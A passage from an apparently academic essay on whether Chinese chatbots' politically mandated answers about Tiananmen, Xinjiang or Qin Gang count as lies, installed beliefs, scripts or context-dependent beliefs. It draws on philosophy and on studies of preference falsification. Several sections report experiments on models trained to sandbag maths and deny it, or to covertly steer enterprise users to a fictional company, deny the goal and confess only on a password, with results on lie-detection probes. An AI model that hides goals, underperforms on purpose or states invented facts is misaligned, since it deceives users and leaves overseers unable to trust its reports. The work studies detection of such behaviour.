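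Casademunt and colleagues obtained a different answer by dropping the chat format. They gave Qwen3-32B a document to continue, in which a "Chinese AI" avoids the question and an "Unbiased AI" then replies. The continuation described restrictions on the Uyghur language in education. But the document makes it obvious what kind of answer should come next. This adds a new pressure on the answer, and the criterion rules out competing incentives.

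Training-instilled belief gives the opposite result. Qwen could hardly have described the restrictions unless its training text covered them. If it could only predict that text well by treating the restrictions as real, then it believes they exist, and its denial is knowingly false. The same reply therefore counts as sincere if the researcher judges belief by the plain question, but as knowingly false if the researcher uses the training text.

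Hollinsworth and colleagues require only one criterion to be met, so their definition could count the model as believing both the claim and its denial. Another problem is that the training text presumably includes official Chinese reports as well as critical ones. A model can predict both by learning what each kind of source tends to write, without having to believe either.

An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests that training a model to have a goal need not make it believe that it has one. They tested a model that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to answer maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and to deny that it was underperforming. Given this training, the denials look like lies, but probes flagged only about one in twenty of them. The researchers argue that the model does not necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when it denies it.

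They did not apply neutral elicitation to political answers. Instead, they had another model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, score how likely each answer to Casademunt and colleagues' questions was to contain a falsehood. They kept only answers with extreme scores, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. These labels identify false answers, but the claim that the models know these answers are false is an inference from the true answers the models sometimes give. The probes' success in picking out the false answers supports that inference.

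### Having a fact and using it

A woman who turned forty last week may say out of habit that she is thirty-nine. She knows her age and would give it correctly if she stopped to think, but she has not lied. Similarly, a model could have the facts about Xinjiang in its weights without using them when it writes the official reply. Its occasional true answers are evidence that it has the facts, but not that the facts played any part in its false answers.

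Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar distinction. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door. But a poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues also describe a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, which is probably reacting to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe anything.

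They suggest testing for habit by changing what the listener appears to believe. If the dog keeps whining after its owner has clearly seen through it, habit is the likelier explanation. A researcher could likewise ask a chatbot about Uyghur schools, first as a user who knows nothing and then as one who has just described the restrictions in detail. If the chatbot gave the same official paragraph both times, it would look more like the dog than the poker player. But the test detects only an intention to deceive, so it cannot distinguish a reflex from a bald-faced lie. Carson's student sticks to his denial even though both he and the dean know it is false.

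A model holds a piece of information if some prompt will draw it out. It knowingly denies that information if it also represents the denial as false while making it. Visible reasoning can be evidence of this. On the Stone Age question, Qwen3.5 described C in its reasoning as a very strong candidate for the real answer before arguing for D, so it had considered the better answer. But it treated accepting D as part of the exercise, which is closer to playing along than to lying.

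A later admission is weaker evidence. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its previous answers, using a prompt designed to remove the pressure. Excluding evasions, the model's reports agreed with the benchmark's labels of honest or lying in 83.6% of cases. But the model makes a new judgement when it is asked about an earlier answer, and it could recognise a falsehood that it had produced by rote. The woman who said thirty-nine would correct herself at once if a friend asked whether she was sure, but her first answer would still have been a slip rather than a lie.

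## The view that the answer is a refusal or a script and asserts nothing

On the script account, a chatbot giving a politically mandated answer tells the user nothing on its own behalf. It may be declining to speak, reproducing a formula or playing a part. Similarly, a railway loudspeaker can announce that a train is on time when it is an hour late, without believing the announcement or lying. On the accounts of installed belief and knowing misstatement, by contrast, the chatbot does speak for itself.

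### Refusals and changes of subject

Kimi's reply "I can't answer this question" makes no claim about the question's subject, so it cannot be false about it. It withholds information, as a press officer's "no comment" does. The refusals that Ablove and colleagues traced to the models also look like scripts, because the models repeat them word for word.

The reason given for a refusal can mislead. "I can't" might mean that the model lacks the information or that someone has forbidden the answer, and the user cannot tell which. "I don't know" is a claim about the speaker, so it can be false. When R1 claimed ignorance about Tiananmen, it withheld the killings and misdescribed what it could tell the user.

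One reply is that a chatbot's claim of ignorance is an empty courtesy, like the "sorry" that often comes before it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because a real apology requires an agent with certain capacities. But a false claim of ignorance can mislead readers whether or not the chatbot is such an agent. A pupil who reads that the model has no information about an event may conclude that there is little to know.

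A deflection does make claims, though about something else. DeepSeek's reply about Zhang Zhan, for instance, made claims about the courts. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate things they do not state. In his example, the writer of a recommendation letter mentions only that a student attends class and writes grammatical English. The reader infers that the student is weak, because a helpful writer would have mentioned anything better. A reader of DeepSeek's reply could similarly infer that a fair court convicted Zhang.

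Software can produce this effect without intending it. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) imagines a program that writes "We are sorry to deliver bad news" to a patient after a cancer test. The program never states the diagnosis, but the patient infers it. Nickel suggests that one can describe this inference by asking what a person would mean by such words, without attributing intentions to the computer.

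The refusal version of this view covers only some mandated answers. China's national standard limits refusals, so developers have a reason to make their models give substantive answers. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that when Chinese models did answer, they disputed the premise of the question, omitted key information or invented facts. Omitting information is close to refusing, but defenders of this view need a different argument to show that an invented fact asserts nothing.

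### Formulas

Nickel describes a simple way to make a machine write. Designers compose sentences with gaps, and the program fills the gaps from its data, as a satnav puts a street name and a distance into a stock instruction. In 1637 René Descartes imagined a cruder machine that asks what you want if you touch it in one spot and cries out in pain if you touch it in another. On the template version of the script account, the word "Taiwan" in a question works like a touch on one of those spots and triggers a passage the model has memorized.

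Some models' answers change with phrasing, which gives this view some support because wording should affect a triggered script more than a belief. Willison (2024) describes Leonard Lin's tests of Qwen2, an older Alibaba model, which gave either the official formula or plain facts about Taiwan depending on how Lin worded the question.

The China Media Project asked Qwen in three languages whether negative foreign opinion endangers China's national security. According to Lingua Sinica, the Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages perceptions. The English answers used stock phrases like the foreign ministry's, including one that blamed "misinformation, misunderstanding or deliberate smearing". This reverses the more familiar pattern, in which questions in Chinese draw the official line. The ministry's phrases may have appeared mostly in English in Qwen's training data,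 since the ministry addresses foreigners, but one question is not enough to confirm this.

Formulas also appear outside political answers. CEIAS cites a 2025 study that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism as well as politics. A slogan in holiday advice looks automatic, but it might also be good imitation if the Chinese tourist material in the training text contains slogans. Human believers, too, bring up their convictions at odd moments. A formula that made no sense in its new context would be better evidence that the model asserts nothing. If a model answered a question about Kosovo's independence from Serbia with the sentence about Taiwan, it would be hard to argue that it was stating a view about Kosovo.

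A trigger would explain only part of the process, because the network may detect a sensitive topic and select a reply in separate steps. R1 sometimes answers such questions with no visible reasoning, which is consistent with a stored reply but does not prove there is one.

The template version does not easily explain how chatbots can argue with users. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that listeners expect people who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their grounds, avoid contradicting it soon after and withdraw it if it proves unsupported. They think advanced chatbots meet these expectations to an impressive degree, while clocks and prerecorded messages fall far short. A template with a gap for the name could produce Qwen's claim that Qin Gang had merely changed posts, but not a defence of that claim over several turns with fresh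 arguments, like the one Slocum and colleagues' Llama model gave for an installed falsehood.

A supporter of the script view can use a looser comparison, to a government spokesman who improvises his wording but may not change the official line. But the spokesman has to understand a hostile question to avoid answering it, and he usually has his own view of the line. If the chatbot is like him in both respects, the script view becomes a version of the view that the chatbot knowingly misstates what it believes. A supporter can avoid this result only by showing that the chatbot deflects questions without having a view of its own about the line.

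### Playing a part

Another version of this view applies the idea of a script to the whole assistant. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that a base model continues text. If the text so far introduces a helpful assistant and shows a few lines of its dialogue, the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would write next. They compare this to improvised theatre rather than scripted drama, because the model does not choose one character in advance. It keeps a range of characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

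Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their view with the game of 20 questions. A person who thinks of an object keeps it in mind throughout, but a chatbot only produces answers that fit the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects. They conclude that a chatbot has no true voice underneath and is "role-play all the way down". In a literal sense, then, it can neither state a falsehood in good faith nor set out to deceive.

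On this view, a model asserts nothing itself but can play characters who make sincere or dishonest assertions. Proponents give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France as the champions. They say it is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. A model that denies the 1989 Tiananmen killings might likewise be playing someone who has read only the official history, or an official who knows they happened.

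Shanahan and colleagues suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly to distinguish invented answers, honest mistakes and deception. Invented answers vary widely in meaning when the model regenerates them, whereas a character that is honestly mistaken gives much the same answer every time. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but it has to adapt its story to what its listener knows. In their example, a car dealer misstates a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and its mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. One person could expose the dealer by posing as each buyer in turn.

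Qwen gave four factual answers about Qin Gang and one denial, which fits none of these patterns well. The answers are neither widely scattered nor a single stable story. They look more like answers from two characters, one of which appears less often, though different search results could also explain the split.

The account is also weakest for post-trained models, and post-training is probably where the mandate has most of its effect. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and they say the effect of reinforcement learning on their metaphor is unclear because the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. Post-training makes one character appear in almost every conversation. The model may then be hard to distinguish from that character, as an actor would be if he played the same man all day, every day, and signed contracts in his name.

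The role-play view also applies to every chatbot answer, not just mandated ones. If the denial of a massacre is not an assertion because a character produces it, then neither is the answer that Paris is the capital of France. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) describes the framing as a way to use human terms for chatbots "with a degree of impunity". That makes it a useful way of talking, but it doesn't settle whether the character believes the official line or is misstating what it knows.

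### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that a chatbot's false statements are bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, not lies or hallucinations. In a passage that Language Log quotes, Frankfurt writes that liars misrepresent the facts or their own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A bullshitter may say true things, but he is not interested in whether they are true. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is designed to produce text that looks like a statement of fact, without any concern for whether it is true.

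Frankfurt's account of bullshit as indifference to the truth describes the political training of chatbots rather well. A developer preparing for China's content test rewards answers that pass, whether they are true, as with the fall in poverty, or false. A model that had learned only what passes would be indifferent to the facts in Frankfurt's sense. But it would still be making statements, as human bullshitters do, so on this account the model isn't lying but is still asserting something.

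Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that a model can answer a factual question without first assessing the answer for truth, but argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this. How much a model bullshits then depends on how it works. Many chatbots answer ordinary questions mostly correctly, which indifference to truth on all topics does not explain. The indifference would have to be limited largely to politics, and anyone making this claim would have to show that the model assesses its other answers for truth but not its political ones.

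### Who makes the statement

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for an entity that can assert. Its output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Some models may meet the first requirement after training for correctness. None meets the second, because a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. Butlin and Viebahn compare the models to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The complaints change the thermometer but do not harm it. If a chatbot asserts nothing, someone else may still be asserting the sentence through it.

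They allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, an idea Nickel developed earlier. In Nickel's example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and leaves the details to her. He is responsible for the purchase even though she does the talking in the shop. Nickel holds that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with "persons or companies, or with nobody at all".

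Another of Nickel's examples is closer to a mandated answer. A coffee retailer pays a satnav's engineers to misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. Nickel calls the directions insincere because the satnav's function is to report the fastest route and its designers deliberately made it fail. It does not matter what the satnav represents internally. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that trains a false account of 1989 into a product sold as a source of information produces insincere speech, even if the model believes the account.

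However, the company did not choose the falsehood freely. If the company is the speaker, Hawley's view of coercion would imply that it does not lie either, at least where it faced a real legal threat. It may still wrong the users it misleads.

It is more natural to treat the state as the speaker when the answer is a fixed formula. Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn distinguish a proxy who reads out a script, and so only conveys someone else's assertion, from one who is free to interpret. The sentence about Taiwan could be the Chinese government's assertion, relayed by a chatbot. It is much less plausible that the government asserted Qwen's line about Qin Gang, since the official announcement gave no reason for his removal. For that line, Qwen would have to be the freer kind of proxy, which makes its own assertions about what its principal thinks, and it would then need the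 understanding and attitudes that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that companies are responsible for most of what their chatbots say. If a voice assistant wrongly tells its owner that the sun is shining, the owner has no reason to resent the manufacturer, which cannot predict or control each remark of a system that keeps learning after it is sold. Löhr accepts that the company is responsible for racist output, which it can correct. By the same reasoning, companies are responsible for mandated answers, because developers train chatbots to give them before release.

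The chain is longer for models built on other models. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi 2025) notes that developers have made many derivatives by further training openly released Chinese models. A firm abroad may put such a model into its own product without knowing that it repeats an official formula. The Chinese developer did not write the answer for that firm's customers and the firm never endorsed it, so this may be a case where, in Nickel's words, "nobody at all" asserts it.

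The reader gets the same sentence whoever is responsible for it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the suggestion that one might call a machine's output "quasi-assertion", and questions whether the speaker's attitudes affect how listeners gain knowledge from it. If they don't, they also make little difference to how listeners acquire false beliefs.

Philosophers also disagree about whether to look for an answer in a system's outward properties or in its internal processes. *Do LLM-based systems such as ChatGPT speak?* (2026) calls the two camps "superficialists" and "deepists". Williams and Bayne think that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who has been to the zoo and answers a question about the day with "zoo!" is on the way to asserting something but doesn't yet meet every condition. They call this proto-assertion and put chatbots in the same broad category,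 with a different mix of abilities. Kimi's one-line refusal has few of the features of an assertion about its subject. Qwen's story about a cadre rotation has more, and would have more still if Qwen defended it when challenged and relied on it in answering other questions.

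## The view that what the model believes depends on the context

On the fourth account, different beliefs can guide a chatbot's assertions in different conversations, so a model that denies the 1989 killings in Chinese and describes them in English can be sincere both times. The account is based on a theory that philosophers devised for people.

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled three beliefs he once held about Princeton: Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three could not all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, with the street's direction in one, the railway's direction in another, and the claim that they were parallel in both. Each fragment was consistent, and different ones guided him in different situations.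 No fragment contained all three claims, so he never reasoned from them together. Once his beliefs were no longer divided, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) describes Lewis pointing along the tracks when someone on the train asks him which way is north, and at right angles to Nassau Street when someone asks him there. Lewis never acts as if Princeton had an impossible geometry, so calling him inconsistent would not explain how he got around town. Egan compares ordinary belief to a map that a person steers by, and fragmented belief to an atlas opened to different pages at different times.

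Which beliefs guide someone can depend on the task as well as the place. Egan adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a shrewd chess player gives his friends sincere but terrible advice, yet plays expertly himself. For a chatbot, the beliefs in use might depend on the language of the question, or on whether the model is answering a user or continuing an article.

### Information that is available for some purposes

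Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, treat context-dependent belief as a matter of access to information. Early computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which contain the same entries as ordinary ones but list them by number. A hacker who had only a number and an ordinary phone book had the name he wanted but no quick way to find it. Human memory has similar limits. In one of their examples, Jack can immediately say that Beatrice Ogden is his neighbour in 23-H, but he can't name the person in 23-H.

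Elga and Rayo record such patterns in an access table. Each row gives a condition, such as being asked a certain kind of question, and the information that the person can use under that condition. The rows may contradict each other. A witness to a crime might confidently pick thin, bearded men out of line-ups, then help a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. Calling her confused about the beard wouldn't distinguish her from a witness who did the reverse, but an access table would. The table also doesn't specify the mechanism behind the pattern, so it could describe creatures with very different minds, and in principle a neural network.

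Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, put the idea into decision theory by representing one state of mind with a family of credence functions, which assign degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. If P_c is the function for condition c, a rational agent in that condition chooses the act a with the highest expected utility, Σ_w P_c(w) · U(a, w), where w is a way the world might be and U(a, w) measures how well a would satisfy the agent's desires in w. A model might have a confidence of 0.99 that the army fired on civilians when it answers in English, and 0.02 when it answers in Chinese. Representing the model with a single confidence of 0.5 would wrongly predict hesitation in both languages.

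Stalnaker held that people believe whatever any one of their belief states entails, so such a model would believe both that the army fired and that it did not. Elga and Rayo reject this rule. They would attribute a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with having it, an idea they take from Eric Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that it can be slightly inaccurate both to say that someone believes a claim and to say that they don't.

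Schwitzgebel's later example, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, is a person who says that all races are equally intelligent but tends to act as though they were not. He counts this as an in-between case of belief but still describes the person as speaking sincerely. A chatbot's denial in Chinese could then be sincere even if nobody could say without qualification that the model believes it.

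### A model with two versions of 1989

Take a hypothetical model that has access to the claim "the army fired on civilians" when it continues an unfinished article or answers a user in English. When it answers in Chinese it lacks that claim, and it tells users that the soldiers fired on no one. The four accounts describe the same three outputs differently:

| Output | Belief varies with context | Installed belief | Knowing misstatement | Script |
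| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing an article: the army fired | The model believes this here | The model imitates writers it takes to be wrong | The model believes this | Predicted text that asserts nothing |
| Answering in English: the army fired | The model believes this here | Hard to explain, since the model should deny it | The model believes this and says so | An ordinary answer, or a part the model plays |
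| Answering in Chinese: the soldiers fired on no one | The model believes this here | The model believes this everywhere | The model asserts this while representing it as false | A trained form of words that asserts nothing |

The Chinese cell could also be empty, like Jack's memory when he starts from the apartment number. The model would then be honest if it said it had no information, and a denial would be made up to fill the gap.

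Egan's remarks on learning suggest how a model could become divided in this way. Some evidence must update only some fragments, because if all evidence updated all of them, they would grow more alike until the division disappeared. If a developer trains a model on approved replies to questions in Chinese, always in the chat format, the training might change only the beliefs that guide Chinese conversations, and not those the model uses to continue articles or answer in English. Training might even favor this division. Egan argues that fragmentation can help people who form beliefs unreliably, because it keeps a bad belief from spreading. Similarly, a model that confined a false claim to the conversations where training rewards it would make fewer mistakes elsewhere.

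But false beliefs sometimes spread beyond the context in which they were trained. The claims that Slocum and colleagues taught with English documents carried over into other languages, though narrower training on chat replies might produce narrower beliefs. Their experiment with an instruction to pretend shows that training can tie a claim to a context, but a model that is only pretending does not believe the claim even in that context.

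### Divided belief and two states that resemble it

If a model denies something about 1989 in Chinese but admits it in English, its belief may differ between the two languages, or it may hold a single belief that it states candidly in English and hides in Chinese. It may also have no stable belief about 1989, so that each answer depends on chance and small differences in wording. Qwen's mixed answers about Qin Gang all came from one question in one language, so they look more like instability than divided belief, unless search results explain them.

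Asking the question repeatedly in each language, with wording changes that shouldn't affect the answer, would show whether the model's answers are stable. If its answers in Chinese vary, the model has no settled view when asked in Chinese. If its answers are consistent within each language but contradict each other across languages, either the model believes different things in different languages or it is more candid in one than in another.

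To tell whether the model's beliefs are divided or it is hiding what it believes, a researcher needs to know what it relies on while it denies the shooting. One way is to ask about hospital admissions that night in the same Chinese conversation. A model with divided beliefs would give an estimate that fits the denial, while a model hiding its belief might give a much higher number, since the question doesn't mention the army. But a low estimate wouldn't settle the matter, because a careful liar would also adjust the figures. A probe of the model's internal states would therefore be more telling. If the probe has proved accurate on ordinary facts in Chinese conversations, it should classify the denial with other statements the model accepts if the model's beliefs are divided, and as false if the model is hiding what it believes.

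### A model with a secret in one tier only

The closest experiment to this concerns a model's goals rather than history. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model, to behave differently depending on one line in its hidden instructions. When the line marked the user as an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about GPUs, the chips used to run AI, towards a fictional rental company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. When the line marked the user as a free-tier user, the model behaved much as it had before training.

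The researchers wanted the goal to be in the model's weights. They first wrote out the goal, with orders to conceal it, in the instructions of a "teacher" model. They then trained a second copy, the "student", to match the teacher's outputs. The student's own instructions never mentioned the goal and gave only the user's tier. The researchers also taught it a password that was meant to make it confess. On new questions, the student behaved as follows:

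| Behaviour | Enterprise | Free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended Bird Labs when asked about GPUs | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
| Revealed the goal on hearing the password | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Denied having the goal under questioning | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |

The one confession on the free tier recited the Bird Labs instructions, so the information was apparently still in the weights, although the model hardly ever had access to it on that tier.

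The model denied the goal equally firmly on both tiers, and a reader could not have told from the answers alone which were lies. On the enterprise tier, the model stated the goal in its visible reasoning almost every time. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and ran a probe on the activations. They measured the probe's performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, where 50% is guessing. The honest answers were the model's denials of goals it lacked.

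For enterprise users, the probe's AUC was 99.7%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, it caught 94% of the lies. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than its error rate on honest answers, and the AUC was 75%. The researchers suggest that the free-tier instructions bring out a separate persona, and that "we might say" this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. An AUC of 75% is still well above guessing, so something distinguished these denials from the honest answers. It could be a trace of the hidden goal or just a difference in subject.

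The Bird Labs case differs from the 1989 case because the true answer depends on the user's tier. The model doesn't promote Bird Labs to free users, so its denial to them is true. A model with a single set of beliefs could believe that it promotes the company only to enterprise customers. It would then be lying to an enterprise customer and telling a free user the truth about their conversation. In the 1989 case, soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing, and that is true whatever language the user writes in. To test for divided belief about a fixed fact, researchers would have to teach a model a false claim on one tier and its negation on the other, then check that the probe classifies each as true on its own tier.

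Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that an earlier exchange could change how their probe scored a denial. The probe's AUC was only 63% on the model trained to fail at maths in English, but rose to 93% when the conversation already contained one of the model's answers to a maths question. This fits the idea that the model's view of itself depends on what the conversation has brought to its attention.

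### Whether the theory can fit anything

Egan acknowledges that the theory explains nothing if a theorist may assign a new belief state to every circumstance, because some set of fragments will then fit any behaviour. If a model denied the killings only on Tuesdays, for example, the theorist could assign it a separate belief state for Tuesdays.

Norby (2014), in *Against fragmentation*, thinks the danger is unavoidable. According to the theory, people who believe a claim act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But Norby argues that a fragment is active only in that it is guiding behaviour. The law then means only that people act as if a claim is true when they act as if it is true. A theorist could add the actual conditions that bring out each belief, but then those conditions would explain the behaviour and the fragments would be redundant.

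Elga and Rayo respond by limiting how finely a table divides up conditions. The table should account for as much of a person's behaviour as possible while remaining a reasonably systematic description. Under that limit, the hypothetical model's table makes predictions that could fail. Language and chat format should affect the answers, but politeness and the user's name should not. Answers under each condition should be stable and fit together, so the Chinese estimate of hospital admissions should be consistent with the Chinese denial. A list of triggers could not make this last prediction, because it would not cover questions that nobody had yet tried.

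The Bird Labs model meets this standard well. One line of its instructions accounts for nearly all the variation, and its behaviour hardly varies within the tests that include the line or within those that omit it. Qwen2 may not meet the standard, because its answers about Taiwan switched between formulaic and factual depending on how Leonard Lin phrased his questions. If each rewording needed its own row, the table would merely list the test results, and it would be more reasonable to say that the model had no stable belief.

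Norby has another objection, which applies even to a short and stable table. People often accept a claim for the purposes of a conversation without believing it. If someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat, a listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may talk as if it were. The listener then acts as if the claim were true in some circumstances, which is enough for belief according to the theory. In the same way, a chatbot might go along with the official account throughout a conversation in Chinese without believing it, and produce the same table as a divided believer.

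One response is to require that fragments correspond to something in how a mind stores information, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) do for people in *The Fragmentation of Belief*. Researchers can examine a model's internals far more directly than a person's, but the available probes may not settle the question, because they can register belief when a model is only going along with a claim, as Slocum and colleagues' first probe apparently did. Sustained argument within the Chinese conversation is a better test. A model that was only going along with the denial should give it up when the user presents strong reasons against it and makes clear that they want the facts. A model with divided beliefs should argue back, at least until something in the conversation lets it draw on what it can say in English.

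## People who hide their views under authoritarian rule, as a comparison

People often go along out of courtesy with claims they don't believe, but under an authoritarian government they may do so to stay out of trouble. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly misrepresenting one's views because of social or political pressure. It is the closest human parallel to a chatbot that knowingly misstates the facts about 1989, and political scientists have several ways to detect it.

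Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, asks why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the movement against him, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that people who come to dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so nobody knows how many there are.

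Timur Kuran's 1995 book on hiding one's views divides the value of taking a public position into three parts. Rasmusen's (1996) *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* illustrates them with a policy scale from 0 to 100. Intrinsic value depends on what society ends up choosing, so for someone who wants 30, it is highest at 30. Expressive value is the satisfaction of speaking one's mind, and Kuran assumes it also peaks at 30. Reputational value comes from how other people respond and might peak at 70. Someone who cares about all three will probably declare a position between 30 and 70.

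Kuran's 1989 model leaves out intrinsic value, the benefit a person gets from the policy itself, because one person's opinion rarely decides what a government does. Let x be a person's private view, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition, and let S be the share of people who publicly back the opposition. Kuran leaves the exact functions open, but in a simple version, joining a camp earns a reward equal to that camp's share of the public, and honesty is worth 1 minus the distance between the person's public and private positions. Backing the government is then worth (1 − S) + (1 − x), and backing the opposition is worth S + x. The person's threshold is the point where these are equal, S = 1 − x. Someone whose x is 0.9 will switch to the opposition once a tenth of the public backs it.

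Suppose ten people with the following views all publicly support the government:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private view, x | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dissenters needed before switching | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The police arrest A's brother, and A denounces the government despite the risk of punishment. B needs one dissenter and follows. C needs two and follows B, and so on down to J, who privately likes the government and now has to hide that. If B's private view had been 0.8 instead of 0.9, B would have needed two dissenters, and A would have protested alone. Someone who observed the ten people before the arrest could not have told whether all of them would protest or only A.

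Rasmusen objects that people also conform because they trust others' judgement, like diners in a Korean restaurant who let one person in the group choose the dishes. Their private views change along with their public ones, so agreement with the government is not by itself evidence of hidden dissent.

### Slogans that nobody has to believe

Preference falsification in Kuran's sense works best when others take it for sincere support. Other accounts of dictatorship describe public loyalty that convinces nobody. *The Power of the Powerless* (Havel, 1979) describes a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. Head office sent him the poster with the vegetables. He has hardly thought about how the world's workers might unite. A woman who had stopped at his window could say whether he had tomatoes, but probably not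 what the slogan was.

According to Havel, the greengrocer displays the poster to signal to his superiors that he is obedient and should be left in peace. If he took it down, he would lose his post as manager and some of his pay, and his children might not get a higher education. Yet he would be ashamed to display a sign reading "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient". The official slogan spares him that shame, because he can always ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting. He is hardly making a claim about the workers, so displaying the slogan is not quite a lie.

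Syrians under Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000, called him their father and a "gallant knight" and signed oaths of loyalty in blood. Wedeen (2000), in *Ambiguities after Asad*, argues that the regime needed them only to act "as if" they revered him. She also argues that the cult was powerful partly because it was unbelievable, since a more absurd performance showed more plainly that the regime could make people take part. Syrians also shared jokes and critical cartoons, which let them discover that their neighbours didn't believe in the cult either, but those who laughed at it still complied.

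The political scientist Haifeng Huang describes a similar effect in China. He distinguishes crude "hard propaganda" from "soft propaganda", which is subtler and more polished. Hard propaganda may persuade nobody. Chinese citizens frequently ridicule the state's main television news programme, for example. But crude messages still show that the state has the resources and organisation to impose them on everyone, and this can deter dissent.

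Mandated answers include both set formulas and invented facts. A chatbot that repeats the same sentence about Taiwan whenever it is asked about the island might remind a Chinese user where the limits are, much as the television news does. Qwen's story about Qin Gang's "cadre rotation" doesn't display anyone's power. It is plausible, and it works only if the reader believes it. The "as if" comparison therefore fits the formulas well but the invented facts poorly.

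### How researchers find hidden dissent

In September 2006 China's leaders dismissed Chen Liangyu, Shanghai's popular Communist Party secretary, and accused him of corruption. Most overseas media said he had lost a power struggle. A national survey was under way at the time. In Shanghai, 119 people were interviewed before the announcement and 281 after it.

Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Lying or Believing?*, used this accident to compare three politically sensitive questions, such as whether respondents agreed that "Following the government can never be wrong", with three less sensitive ones: how happy respondents were, whether the courts always sided with the government in major cases, and which group had gained most in the past ten years. They measured how the answers changed in Shanghai after the announcement and subtracted the change in other provinces over the same period.

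Agreement with the sensitive statements rose by between 0.14 and 0.32 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Happiness fell by 0.51 and belief that the courts were independent by 0.42. If residents had believed the corruption charge, more of them should have named government officials as the decade's winners, but there was no significant change. Jiang and Yang concluded that Shanghai residents were expressing more support for the government while feeling less.

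That conclusion depends on what the unhappiness meant. Jiang and Yang suggest that people mourned a capable local leader, or feared that the central government would now act against the city's economy. Someone who believed the charges could have had the same fear. Their evidence from the interviewers is harder to explain without misreporting, because an interviewer's age might well change what people are willing to say about the government but would not change what they think of it. After the purge, older interviewers, whom respondents could more easily mistake for state agents, heard more support than other factors predicted. Before the purge, support had no significant link with the interviewer's age.

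The gap was widest among wealthy and highly educated people, frequent internet users, public employees, and the generation that grew up during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976. Jiang and Yang had expected this, because people hide their views only if they have both access to information that contradicts the official account and something to lose.

Another method, the list experiment, lets people express a view without revealing it. Researchers show one group three harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.3, researchers infer from the difference of 0.7 that 70% of the second group support Xi.

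Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, compared list experiments with direct questions in China and estimated self-censorship at 16 to 22 percentage points. *Making the List*, by Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang, also found that Chinese respondents overreport their trust in the government, by 5 to 14 points.

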